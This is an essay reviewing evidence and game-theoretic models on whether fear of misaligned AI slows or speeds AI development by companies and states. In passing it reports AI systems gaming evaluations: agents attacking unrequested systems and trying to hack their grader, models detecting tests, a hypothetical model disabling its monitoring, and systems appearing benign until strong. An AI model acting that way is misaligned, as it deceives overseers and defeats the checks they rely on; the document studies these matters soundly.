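# Does fear of misaligned AI restrain developers and states? The evidence

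## The question and how to test it

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The worry that such a system could escape human control is older than the technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, traces the worry to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Some people who now build the most capable systems share it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, names loss of control first among the risks of AI.

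People disagree about how fear of misaligned AI affects the pace of AI development. Some hold that it slows down the frontier companies (those that train the most capable models) and the governments behind them. Others hold that it makes them hurry, so that a builder they trust develops advanced AI first. The fear may also change what companies and governments say without changing their pace.

### What the fear is about

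Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system. Published definitions differ in how severe the loss must be. The *International AI Safety Report* reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a broader definition, under which developers have lost control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behavior. Much of what current models do might already meet that definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed existing definitions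 to find one that policymakers could use, but found no sufficient consensus.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes a passive version, in which people gradually hand decisions to AI systems that never resist anyone. The argument about racing and restraint mostly concerns the active version, in which a system works against the people overseeing it.

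Misuse is a different danger, in which people use an AI system to do harm. A company that withholds a model because criminals could use it to break into banks has shown that it fears misuse, but not that it fears misalignment. The two fears are easy to confuse in practice because the same hacking skill would help both a criminal and a misaligned system.

Developers may fear their own models because they cannot fully predict how the models will behave. They do not write the behavior line by line but set up a training process that reinforces some outputs over others. The *International AI Safety Report* describes researchers who trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but the answers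 were no more correct than before. Testing catches some of these problems, but models now regularly detect when they are being tested. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) had already pointed out, before such models existed, that a system could look benevolent while it was weak and under examination, then do great harm once it was stronger. Amodei gives an example from 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Experts still disagree widely on whether any of this leads to catastrophe. Some consider loss of control implausible, and others think human extinction is plausible.

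### Three claims and where they come from

The first claim is that fear of losing control makes an actor slow down, hold back or stop. An early version appears in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosopher's analysis of the idea that AI systems could design better AI systems in a runaway sequence. David Chalmers listed "motivational defeaters" among the obstacles that might prevent this. As such a sequence drew closer, most people might become reluctant to build the systems, or somebody might block the work by legal, financial or military means. He thought these were the most likely obstacles, but found it far from obvious that any obstacle would appear.

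The second claim, that fear spurs racing, appears in a footnote to the same paper. Chalmers had asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, whether the American government might try to prevent advanced AI because of its risks. The consensus was that it would not, since holding back would only raise the chance that a foreign power got there first. A year later Shulman and Armstrong discussed both possibilities and added a reason to expect racing. An accident would threaten all of humanity, while only the winner would get the benefits of being first, so each competitor has a motive to take more risk than is good for everyone collectively.

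Companies arrived at the same reasoning. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who went on to lead OpenAI, emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The email came out in a lawsuit and is reproduced by Internal Tech Emails in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. For states, the best-known statement is *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued that the survival of the free world was at stake in the race and asked whether it could avoid destroying itself on the way. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he answered that the leading country can "cashed in" a healthy lead later, by giving up some of it to work on safety when the danger peaks. Katzke and Futerman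 (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that the assumptions that would motivate an American race also imply that the race is extremely dangerous.

Aschenbrenner's version can be tested because it predicts that those who hurry now in order to be careful later will eventually be careful. If their lead keeps growing and they never use it to take more care, the safety argument was not influencing their behavior.

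The third claim is that fear changes what developers and states say but does not slow AI development. The stronger part, about pace, comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. He wrote that progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. He argued that advances brought such great economic and military advantages that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". The idea that fear would still show up in speeches and company policies is a later addition.

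Much of the evidence offered for the second claim supports the third instead. The second claim covers actors that race because they fear loss of control, not those that race for money or military power despite that fear. The West Point answer falls somewhere between the two. The cadets and staff thought American AI was dangerous and foreign AI more dangerous, but it is unclear whether they meant the foreign AI itself or the government controlling it.

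The same actor can accept both the argument for racing and the argument for restraint. In one essay, Amodei asks the industry to slow down, writes that building AI too fast is reckless, and writes that not building it "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers." A company can be founded on the first argument and delay a model because of the second. It therefore makes more sense to judge decisions one at a time than to sort companies into cautious and reckless camps.

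### Why the answer matters

If fear restrains AI developers and states, a reliable method of controlling AI might remove that restraint. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a system while a legible problem remains unsolved, but they may deploy without noticing more obscure problems. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the obscure ones. By this argument, some safety research has low or even negative value. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh that also links lower risk to more racing. In that model, low risk sustains a perpetual race between two firms, while high risk rules it out.

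The harm from losing the fear that restrains developers and states depends on how well the alignment method works. If the method does keep AI under control, losing that fear does little harm, at least as far as loss of control is concerned. The danger is a partial solution that looks complete. Rendall and colleagues warn of this complacency and compare it to the way governments came to assume that nuclear deterrence would work forever.

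The argument depends on decision-makers wanting to stop when they can see unsolved problems, which one reader of Dai's post called "the halt assumption". Several readers doubted it. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Musk's company xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving its chatbot Grok. That incident involved offensive output, so it is weak evidence of how officials would react to a system that resisted shutdown. But the doubt is reasonable, and if these readers are right, safety researchers can solve legible problems without worrying that they are speeding anything up.

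If fear spurs racing, public warnings about AI may bring the danger closer. If fear does not affect the pace, anyone who wants to slow AI development will need law, treaties or control of computing chips, because persuading those building AI that the danger is real will not be enough.

### Why public statements prove little

Statements by companies and governments cannot settle whether fear of misaligned AI restrains them, because both have reasons to sound careful and reasons to sound threatened, whatever they believe.

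A frontier company that sounds careful may win over customers, recruits and lawmakers. Warning that a product could be dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have drawn accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit the company they are supposed to constrain. These accusations may be unfair, but the statements alone cannot show that, because a sincere company and a calculating one would publish much the same text.

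Companies and governments can also benefit from sounding threatened. A company can point to a Chinese rival to argue against regulation, and a government can do the same to argue for spending. Rendall and colleagues report that much of the lobbying around the supposed race comes from the American technology industry, and suggest that some of those involved may be deliberately exaggerating the threat while others believe what they say. They also observe that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which would be odd if it thought it was in a race for survival.

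Silence is also weak evidence. A company that delays a model because it fears losing control of it may prefer to blame technical problems, since admitting the fear could hurt its sales and legal position. Private documents help because their writers did not expect the public to read them, but those writers may still have been trying to persuade someone. In a 2015 email, for example, Altman pitched a new AI project to a very rich potential backer.

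### Five tests and a scale

Decisions are better evidence than statements, provided that they pass some tests.

One test is whether the developer or state gave up time, money or a lead over rivals by acting. Postponing a product that nobody could have sold yet does not meet this test.

A company that delays releasing a model may fear losing control of it, but the usual alternative explanations are misuse, a product that is not good enough, a shortage of computing power, fear of lawsuits and a wish for publicity. The way the delay ends is often a clue. A delay for lack of computing power ends when the chips arrive, and one over misuse ends when the filters against dangerous requests work. If the worry was control, the company should be waiting for better results on tests of the model's own conduct. Who keeps using the model in the meantime is also a clue, because a company that distrusts the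 model itself has reason to restrict its own staff, while one worried only about criminals can let them carry on.

The hardest test is working out what would have happened without the fear, because nobody can observe that. Earlier schedules, budgets and the behavior of less worried rivals give some idea. Shulman and Armstrong give a cautionary example from the Manhattan Project, whose physicists considered whether a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere and judged it extremely improbable. The test went ahead, but this is weak evidence of whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a catastrophe, since no leader believed he faced that choice.

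We can judge the length of a delay against the actor's lead over its nearest rival or against the speed of progress. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 found that the length of task AI agents can handle on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a six-week delay is about a fifth of a doubling. If progress speeds up, as Amodei says it has since about the summer of 2026, six weeks is a larger share of a doubling.

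Did rivals slow down too? Suppose that the leading company is ahead by a time *L* and pauses alone for a time *D*. The next level of capability then arrives either when the leader resumes and reaches it, *D* late, or when the runner-up reaches it, *L* late, whichever comes sooner. The world's frontier slips by the smaller of the two:

slip = min(*D*, *L*)

If a company that is three months ahead pauses for a year, it delays the frontier by at most three months. The delay is even shorter if the runner-up speeds up in response.

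A four-step scale makes it possible to compare cases:

1. Statement: somebody with authority says that the danger calls for caution.
2. Written pledge: the actor publishes a commitment to slow down or stop under stated conditions.
3. Costly action: the actor gives up time, money or a lead, and loss of control is a substantial part of the reason.
4. Lasting slowdown: capabilities grow more slowly for a sustained period, and rivals do not cancel out the effect.

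The same steps apply to racing, from talk of having to be first up to a lasting acceleration, but the third step is then much weaker evidence. Slowing down usually loses money, so a company that does it probably has a reason other than profit, whereas a company would hurry for profit anyway. Evidence for the racing effect has to show that fear brought in a competitor who would otherwise have stayed out, or made an existing one go faster than profit alone would explain.

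Larkfield, an invented company, is sixteen weeks ahead of its nearest rival. In March its chief executive tells a newspaper that AI could escape human control (step one). In April it publishes a safety framework, a written policy that sets safeguards for each dangerous capability, and promises to hold back any model that disables its monitoring (step two). In June a new model disables its monitoring during a test. Larkfield postpones the release by ten weeks, loses sales, and bars its own staff from using the model until a retrained version passes. The meeting minutes list the failed test as the reason.

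The servers Larkfield needed for the launch were going to arrive six weeks late anyway, so fear accounts for only four of the ten weeks of delay. Those four weeks are a quarter of the company's lead and about an eighth of a doubling at the seven-month rate. The delay still counts as step three, but only for those four weeks. Larkfield started pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of building one) on schedule, and no rival changed its plans. To reach step four, Larkfield would have had to delay the next model as well, and its rivals would have had to wait too.

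## What mathematical models of a race predict

Game theorists describe a race with a few numbers: what a side gains by winning, what it gets if another side wins, and what it would lose in a catastrophe. They then work out which choice serves each side best, given what the other side does. The models show what has to be true for fear of misaligned AI to slow a race, and when the same fear would speed it up. They cannot show how companies and governments really behave. The section on experiments covers how people play such games.

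### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the model that most later ones start from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 if the winning AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, to 1, where it considers that win as bad as a disaster.

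Suppose that everyone knows how capable every team is, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. That gives it a probability of about *s* − Δ of winning safely, whereas letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore afford no more safety than

*s* = Δ / *e*

or full safety if the ratio exceeds 1. With a lead of 0.3 and total enmity, the leader settles for a safety level of 0.3, and the world runs a 70% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6. If the top two teams are level, neither takes any precautions at all. More teams can make things worse, and so, surprisingly, can more information: in *Racing to the precipice* the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

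The model explains why competition erodes safety, but we can learn little from it about fear. It assigns a value of 0 to both a disaster and total defeat by an enemy, so no team can consider extinction worse than losing. Teams also can't choose to stay out of the race. Later models allow both.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. In a trust dilemma (also called a stag hunt, a kind of coordination game), each side prefers to wait if the other waits and to race if the other races. Mutual waiting and mutual racing are both stable, because neither side gains by changing course alone. Two governments can therefore end up racing simply because each expects the other to.

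Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work) is a trust dilemma, rather than the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing usually assume. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a government does better on average by holding back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. They therefore think a treaty could work even if inspectors could not catch every violation.

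Katzke and Futerman rate racing so poorly because they accept an assumption that motivates it, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. A rival that believed this might attack the data centers before the project was finished. A system able to defeat armies would also be the worst possible system to lose control of, and it would probably have to emerge too fast for anyone to develop ways of controlling it. Whoever controlled it could also dominate their own country. Only one of these dangers is misaligned AI, so a government could do exactly what Katzke and Futerman recommend out of fear of war.

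They also give an example in which fear does not restrain anyone. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and is 90% confident of controlling it, which leaves a 10% chance of a disaster that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build the system instead, ending either in loss of control or in Chinese military dominance. A government that puts its own survival first counts those two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds because a 10% risk of ruin is better than a 20% risk. Expecting ruin to be even worse would not change its decision, because that makes both options worse in the same proportion. It would be safer to hold back only if the chance of China building the system were below 10%.

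Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from the racers' own picture and revise it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as people across all kinds of mental work.) Their opening numbers form a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Value at the start | Value after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Racing alone | 4 | 3 |
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 |
| Both sides race | 2 | 1 |
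| Waiting while the rival races | 0 | 0 |

They lower the value of a mutual race because it raises several catastrophic risks at once, including a takeover by misaligned AI and a preventive war. They lower the value of racing alone because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. A rival only slightly behind might still be able to defend itself, and it could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centers. Fear of losing control also lowers the value of racing alone. If AI systems improve each other so fast that one country pulls far ahead, that country is also more likely to lose control of them, in which case it would gain nothing from its lead.

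The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, and that ranking gives restraint weak support. Racing and waiting are tied at 3 if the rival waits, and racing is better if the rival races, so a government with those preferences would have no firm reason to wait. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the case for waiting would be stronger if catastrophe were much worse than a rival's dominance, a possibility they leave out of the table. They rely instead on the claim that each side can influence the other through deterrence and agreements, and that a country that starts racing makes its rival more likely to race.

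Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, calculated how much fear would turn one game into the other. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers harm from misuse and conflict between great powers as well as from misaligned AI.

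Accelerating against a slow rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. That is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and it costs *c*. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a coordination game if *c* is larger. Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a slow country keeps a 25% chance of being first. Accelerating then gains 0.25 × 8 = 2, so mutual restraint becomes stable once the shared cost exceeds 2. It never becomes the only stable outcome, however. If the rival has already accelerated, both countries will pay *c* anyway, and a country that joins in gains 2 at no further cost.

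Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds. AGI arrives in each round with probability *r*, and until then the countries earn returns from ordinary AI. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable when

*r* / (1 − *r*) × (gain from accelerating − *c*) < baseline return − accelerated return

The last two terms are a country's returns, before AGI arrives, from keeping to the baseline and from accelerating alone. When AGI is probably far away, *r* is small and these ordinary returns determine the country's choice, so countries could hold back without fear if steady development has the higher return. As AGI gets closer, the balance between fear and the first-mover advantage determines the choice instead.

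All this assumes that the two governments agree about the danger. The outcome also depends on how they compare catastrophe with victory, and a 2026 blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a formula for this. If winning is worth *W*, catastrophe is a loss of *C*, and neither side gains or loses when nobody builds, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma once the probability of catastrophe exceeds *W* / (*W* + *C*). That threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. The post was a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence would need a probability "well north of 50%". That is right only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. One commenter pointed out that some leaders may see it that way, since they might hope that superintelligence will save them from dying of old age.

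### A worked example

One set of assumed numbers makes these arguments easier to compare. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a rival whose AI is safe is worth 0, and waiting together is worth 0.5 to each side. A catastrophe is worth −*C* to each side. Its probability is 0 if neither side races, 0.2 if one does and 0.3 if both do. A side that races alone always finishes first, and if both race, each has an equal chance of finishing first.

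The expected payoff of a choice is the value of each possible outcome times its probability, added up. A lone racer, for example, has a 0.8 chance of getting 1 and a 0.2 chance of losing *C*. One side's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0.5 | −0.2*C* |
| **Race** | 0.8 − 0.2*C* | 0.35 − 0.3*C* |

If the rival waits, racing is better when 0.8 − 0.2*C* > 0.5, which means that *C* is below 1.5. If the rival races, racing is better when 0.35 − 0.3*C* > −0.2*C*, which means that *C* is below 3.5. That leaves three ranges:

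- With *C* below 1.5, racing pays whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- With *C* between 1.5 and 3.5, waiting pays only if the rival waits too. This is a trust dilemma.
- With *C* above 3.5, waiting pays whatever the rival does.

Within the trust dilemma, more fear lowers the trust a side needs before it should wait. At *C* = 2, a side should wait only if it thinks the rival is at least 60% likely to wait. At *C* = 3, about 14% is enough. In this example, more fear always favors restraint. As fear grows, a deal first becomes possible, then depends less on trust, and finally becomes unnecessary.

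Now suppose that a second racer adds no danger, so the probability of catastrophe is 0.2 whether one side races or both do. The payoff from a mutual race becomes 0.4 − 0.2*C*, while the payoff from waiting as the rival races is still −0.2*C*. Racing is better by 0.4 whatever the value of *C*, so a side that was sure its rival would race would race too.

### The catastrophe that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a theory of the AI race on this cancellation. Two sides are close to AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy first. Deployment costs *I*. With probability π the AI is safe and worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each side *C*. The expected payoffs are:

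Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*C* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*C*

The term for the catastrophe is the same in both lines, because staying behind does not protect anyone from somebody else's misaligned AI. When a side compares leading with following, the term cancels. Deploying first is better as soon as

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

and *C* does not appear in this condition.

The harm from a catastrophe, *C*, does affect whether deployment is worth the risk. With a deployment cost of 1, an 80% chance of safety and no prize for the follower, leading beats following once the prize exceeds 1.25. But the leader expects a net gain only if the prize exceeds 3.75 when *C* is 10, or 26.25 when *C* is 100. Tan calls the range between the lower and higher thresholds the suicide region, where a side deploys even though it expects a net loss. For example, with a prize of 2 and a *C* of 10, the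 leader expects −1.4 but deploys anyway because the follower expects −2. The region widens as *C* grows, so the worse the possible catastrophe, the more often rational players take a gamble they would refuse if they were alone.

Nuclear deterrence works differently in Tan's account. A state that does not strike first can remain at peace, so its payoff from waiting includes no catastrophe to offset the one it risks by striking. The more destructive the war would be, the more a state would have to gain to justify striking first.

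Tan finds the theory consistent with events in 2024 and 2025, when the United States and China sped up AI development while experts were warning of extinction. But two countries that ignored the warnings and wanted the money would also have sped up.

### Pausing out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues, by contrast, that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve each country's own interest. In its model, two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, can either race or pause and put safety first. If a country races and wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and the harm from a catastrophe is *C*, which can be greater than 1.

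A country that races gets a boost *B* = 0.15/σ over one that pauses, where σ measures how uncertain the technology is. Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. Pausing is then the better choice if

*C* > (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *q* − 1 when the rival pauses, and

*C* > (0.85*W* / 0.15) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × *q* − 1 when the rival races.

These thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9 for two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1). With σ = 0.2 they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing gives less of an advantage when it is less certain what success requires. So in both cases, a country that is fearful enough pauses even if its rival is racing.

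The reason is that a country that pauses can still win. In the low-uncertainty case, it has about an 18% chance of beating an equally capable racer, and if it wins, its AI is safe. Pausing therefore makes the world safer even when the other side refuses to join. If both pause, one of them still ends up with superintelligence, so the "moratorium" in this model is a slow and careful race. The result is less relevant to a treaty under which nobody builds superintelligence.

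Unequal capability changes who holds back. If the frontrunner would win about 88% of equal contests, then at σ = 0.1 and *C* = 2 it pauses whatever the laggard does, while the laggard races whatever the frontrunner does. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion. The frontrunner can risk being cautious, and the laggard sees its only chance to win. One cautious company at the front would therefore fit the model's prediction, and would not show that fear was restraining the others.

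They think the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising, and cite open letters, polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. Most of this evidence is talk, and a government may also set up a safety institute because it worries about misuse.

### What divides Tan from the optimists

The disagreement is not about how bad a catastrophe would be. It comes from assumptions about whether the race is already under way, whether a second racer adds risk, and what losing is worth. Changing the assumptions about added risk and about losing moves the thresholds in the worked example:

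| Assumption | Racing always pays if *C* is below | Waiting always pays if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| A second racer adds no risk | 1.5 | never |
| A side believes its own AI is safer | 4 | never |
| Losing is worth 0.4 instead of 0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Losing is worth −1 instead of 0 | 1.5 | 8 |

**Is the race already under way?** Abraham and colleagues analyze the choice to start racing, while Tan assumes the rival is already accelerating and analyzes the choice to deploy. Both can be right because they address different moments. In the worked example with equal risks, the size of the catastrophe cancels out completely, leaving fear no influence, only when a side is certain its rival will race. That is a strong assumption. At *C* = 10, a side should wait if it sees at least a 19% chance that its rival will wait, and at *C* = 100 a 2% chance is enough.

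Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum denied in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way. They noted that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were publishing models for anyone to download. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. Tan accepts that a leader has time to be careful if it can verify, by monitoring its rival, that the rival is far from finishing. The same monitoring could cause a panic later if it showed that the rival was about to succeed.

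When a rival is already racing, the effect of fear depends on whether joining the race changes the probability of catastrophe. A larger *C*, the harm a catastrophe would do, is a reason to stay out if joining raises that probability and a reason to join if joining lowers it. If joining leaves the probability unchanged, *C* cancels and fear doesn't affect the decision.

Tan assumes that the risk of catastrophe is the same whether one side races or both do. Abraham and colleagues assume this too in their main model, although they list it among the assumptions worth changing. The assumption makes sense if the first superintelligence determines the outcome, for instance by preventing anyone from building another. It makes less sense if several systems can exist side by side. One commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* observed that if the loser's misaligned AI can also cause a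 catastrophe, mutual waiting can become the only stable outcome over a range of high probabilities. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation. A close race may also be more dangerous than a lone sprint because each side takes fewer safety precautions, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

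A side may also believe that joining the race would lower the risk, because its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its own AI would cause a catastrophe 10% of the time and the rival's 30%, and puts the risk at 20% if both race. If the rival races, racing is now better than waiting by 0.45 + 0.1*C*, so the more this side fears a catastrophe, the more it gains by racing. Tan calls the extra incentive the saviour premium and defines it as *C* times the difference between the two sides' chances of building a safe AI. In Tan's model, with the deployment cost of 1 and the catastrophe of 10 used above, a developer who rates its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 70% has a premium of 1. This offsets the deployment cost, so the developer would deploy an AI with no economic value to get there before its rival.

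This is the mathematical form of the argument that fear makes developers hurry. It requires only that a developer believe itself safer than its rival. Two rivals can both believe this, and at least one of them will be wrong.

**What is losing worth?** Tan assumes that the follower gets almost nothing. If losers share in the benefits, competitors have less reason to hurry, and with equal shares the threshold for deploying first becomes infinite. Tan also gives a formula for the follower's share that would make a race as cautious as a planner who cared about both sides. With a deployment cost of 1, an 80% chance of safety and a catastrophic loss of 10, the follower would need 40% of the prize. Tan suggests treaties that share the winnings and require a large deposit, which a developer forfeits if it deploys an AI without a safety certificate. The deposit works because only that developer loses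 it, so it does not cancel out.

The opposite belief, that losing means subjugation, makes a race much harder to leave. If losing is worth −1 in the worked example, a side facing a racing rival holds back only when *C* exceeds 8. The lower threshold, which applies to a side that expects its rival to wait, stays at 1.5 because that side is not afraid of losing. Fear of a rival's victory can therefore keep two countries racing, but it cannot by itself turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

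### Whether lesser disasters would deter

Contrary to what many people expect, Tan predicts that a serious but survivable accident would slow the race only if it led governments to change the payoffs, through liability or shared winnings. The paper's examples of such accidents include a trading program that sets off a market crash and an AI system that cuts power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid. An accident like this might convince both sides that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but that only raises *C*, which cancels. If each side thinks it is the more careful one, the accident increases the saviour premium and the race speeds up.

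The other models' predictions differ. In the original worked example, an accident that raised *C* from 1 to 2 would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, and one that raised it from 3 to 4 would make both sides stop. Abraham and colleagues mention that minor accidents could also cause a public backlash that stalls development and shrinks the first-mover advantage.

Even Tan's formula leaves some room for deterrence. The size of the catastrophe cancels out, but its probability does not entirely, because an AI that is likely to escape control is also less likely to deliver the prize. If an accident lowered the estimated chance of safety from 80% to 40%, the prize needed to justify deploying first would double, from 1.25 to 2.5. That would stop a race for a modest prize, but it would hardly matter to people who believe they are competing for control of the world.

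This prediction is at least testable. If rivals slow down after an accident before any law or treaty has changed their incentives, that counts heavily against Tan's account. The attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026 provides an early test, which the section on delayed and withheld models examines.

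## Experiments, war games and surveys

People do not always choose the strategy that is optimal in a model. Fear may influence them more or less than the model implies, and they may care about things that the payoffs leave out. Researchers use experiments and war games to see what people do in simplified versions of the AI race, and surveys to find out what they fear and want.

### A race for money

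Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up volunteers online and asked them to play two companies racing for "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI. In each round both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more at once, whatever the rival did:

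| Player's choice | Payoff if rival plays Safe | Payoff if rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so nobody knew how long the race would be. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2. Players who tied split it.

Unsafe play could cost the winner everything. The chance of such a setback was

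setback risk = maximum risk × (Unsafe choices / rounds played)

Different groups played under the same rules except for the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. At 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing all earnings from the race, including the prize. The loser faced no such risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting any data. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and they expected a player's appetite for risk to influence the choice. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels, and their appetite for risk, measured before the race by which of six gambles they picked, did not predict their choices.

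The rules may explain part of the first result. If a race lasts nine rounds and both players always choose Safe, each gets 9 units from the rounds and half the prize, or 59 in all. A player who chooses Unsafe once while the rival stays Safe wins by half a step and collects 110.4 units unless there is a setback. The chance of a setback is only 6.7% if the maximum is 60%, and 10% if it is 90%, so the player can expect about 103 units in the first case and 99 in the second. The higher maximum therefore makes little difference.

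But if both players always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 27 units when the maximum risk is 60% and only 7 when it is 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that the stable ones begin with an Unsafe move when the maximum is 60%. At 90%, the only stable strategy is to begin with Safe and then copy the rival. Rational players should therefore have become more careful as the risk rose, but on average these players did not.

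A lower risk may have made players bolder. After seeing their first results, Fernández Domingos and Han added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. In a simple comparison, the gap between this group and each of the others is statistically significant. (One caption in the paper reverses the direction of the gap, but the averages are clear.) However, South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and only 23% of the 60% group, and the gap is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

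### Copying the rival

The experiment did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions, so they looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. These findings are exploratory and need a new experiment to confirm them, because researchers who search data for patterns will find some by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. A player's odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, depending on the statistical model. In the preregistered type of model, the estimate falls to about 1.3 times and narrowly misses significance (*p* = 0.057). That type of model allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, and these differences may explain part of the apparent copying.

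The evidence that falling behind made players less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed model, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only after both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. That result barely reaches significance (*p* = 0.048) and disappears if the model omits each player's opening move. In a simpler model, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the pattern to a fear of falling behind, but they inferred this fear from players' moves.

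The experiment also does not show how much of the unsafe play came from competition, because every player had a rival and there was no comparison group that developed the same technology without one.

Copying is expected in a trust dilemma, but people also copy each other in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, so it does not show which game the players thought they were in. It does suggest that one company's visible haste can lead others to hurry, even if none of them has changed its mind about the danger.

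### A private setback is not a shared catastrophe

A player in this experiment could avoid the setback by playing Safe or by losing, but neither would protect anyone from a catastrophe caused by a rival's misaligned AI. The setback is more like the risk a company takes when it rushes out a faulty product that could bankrupt it. Because the setback hits only the winner, it does not cancel out as the shared catastrophe in Tan's model does.

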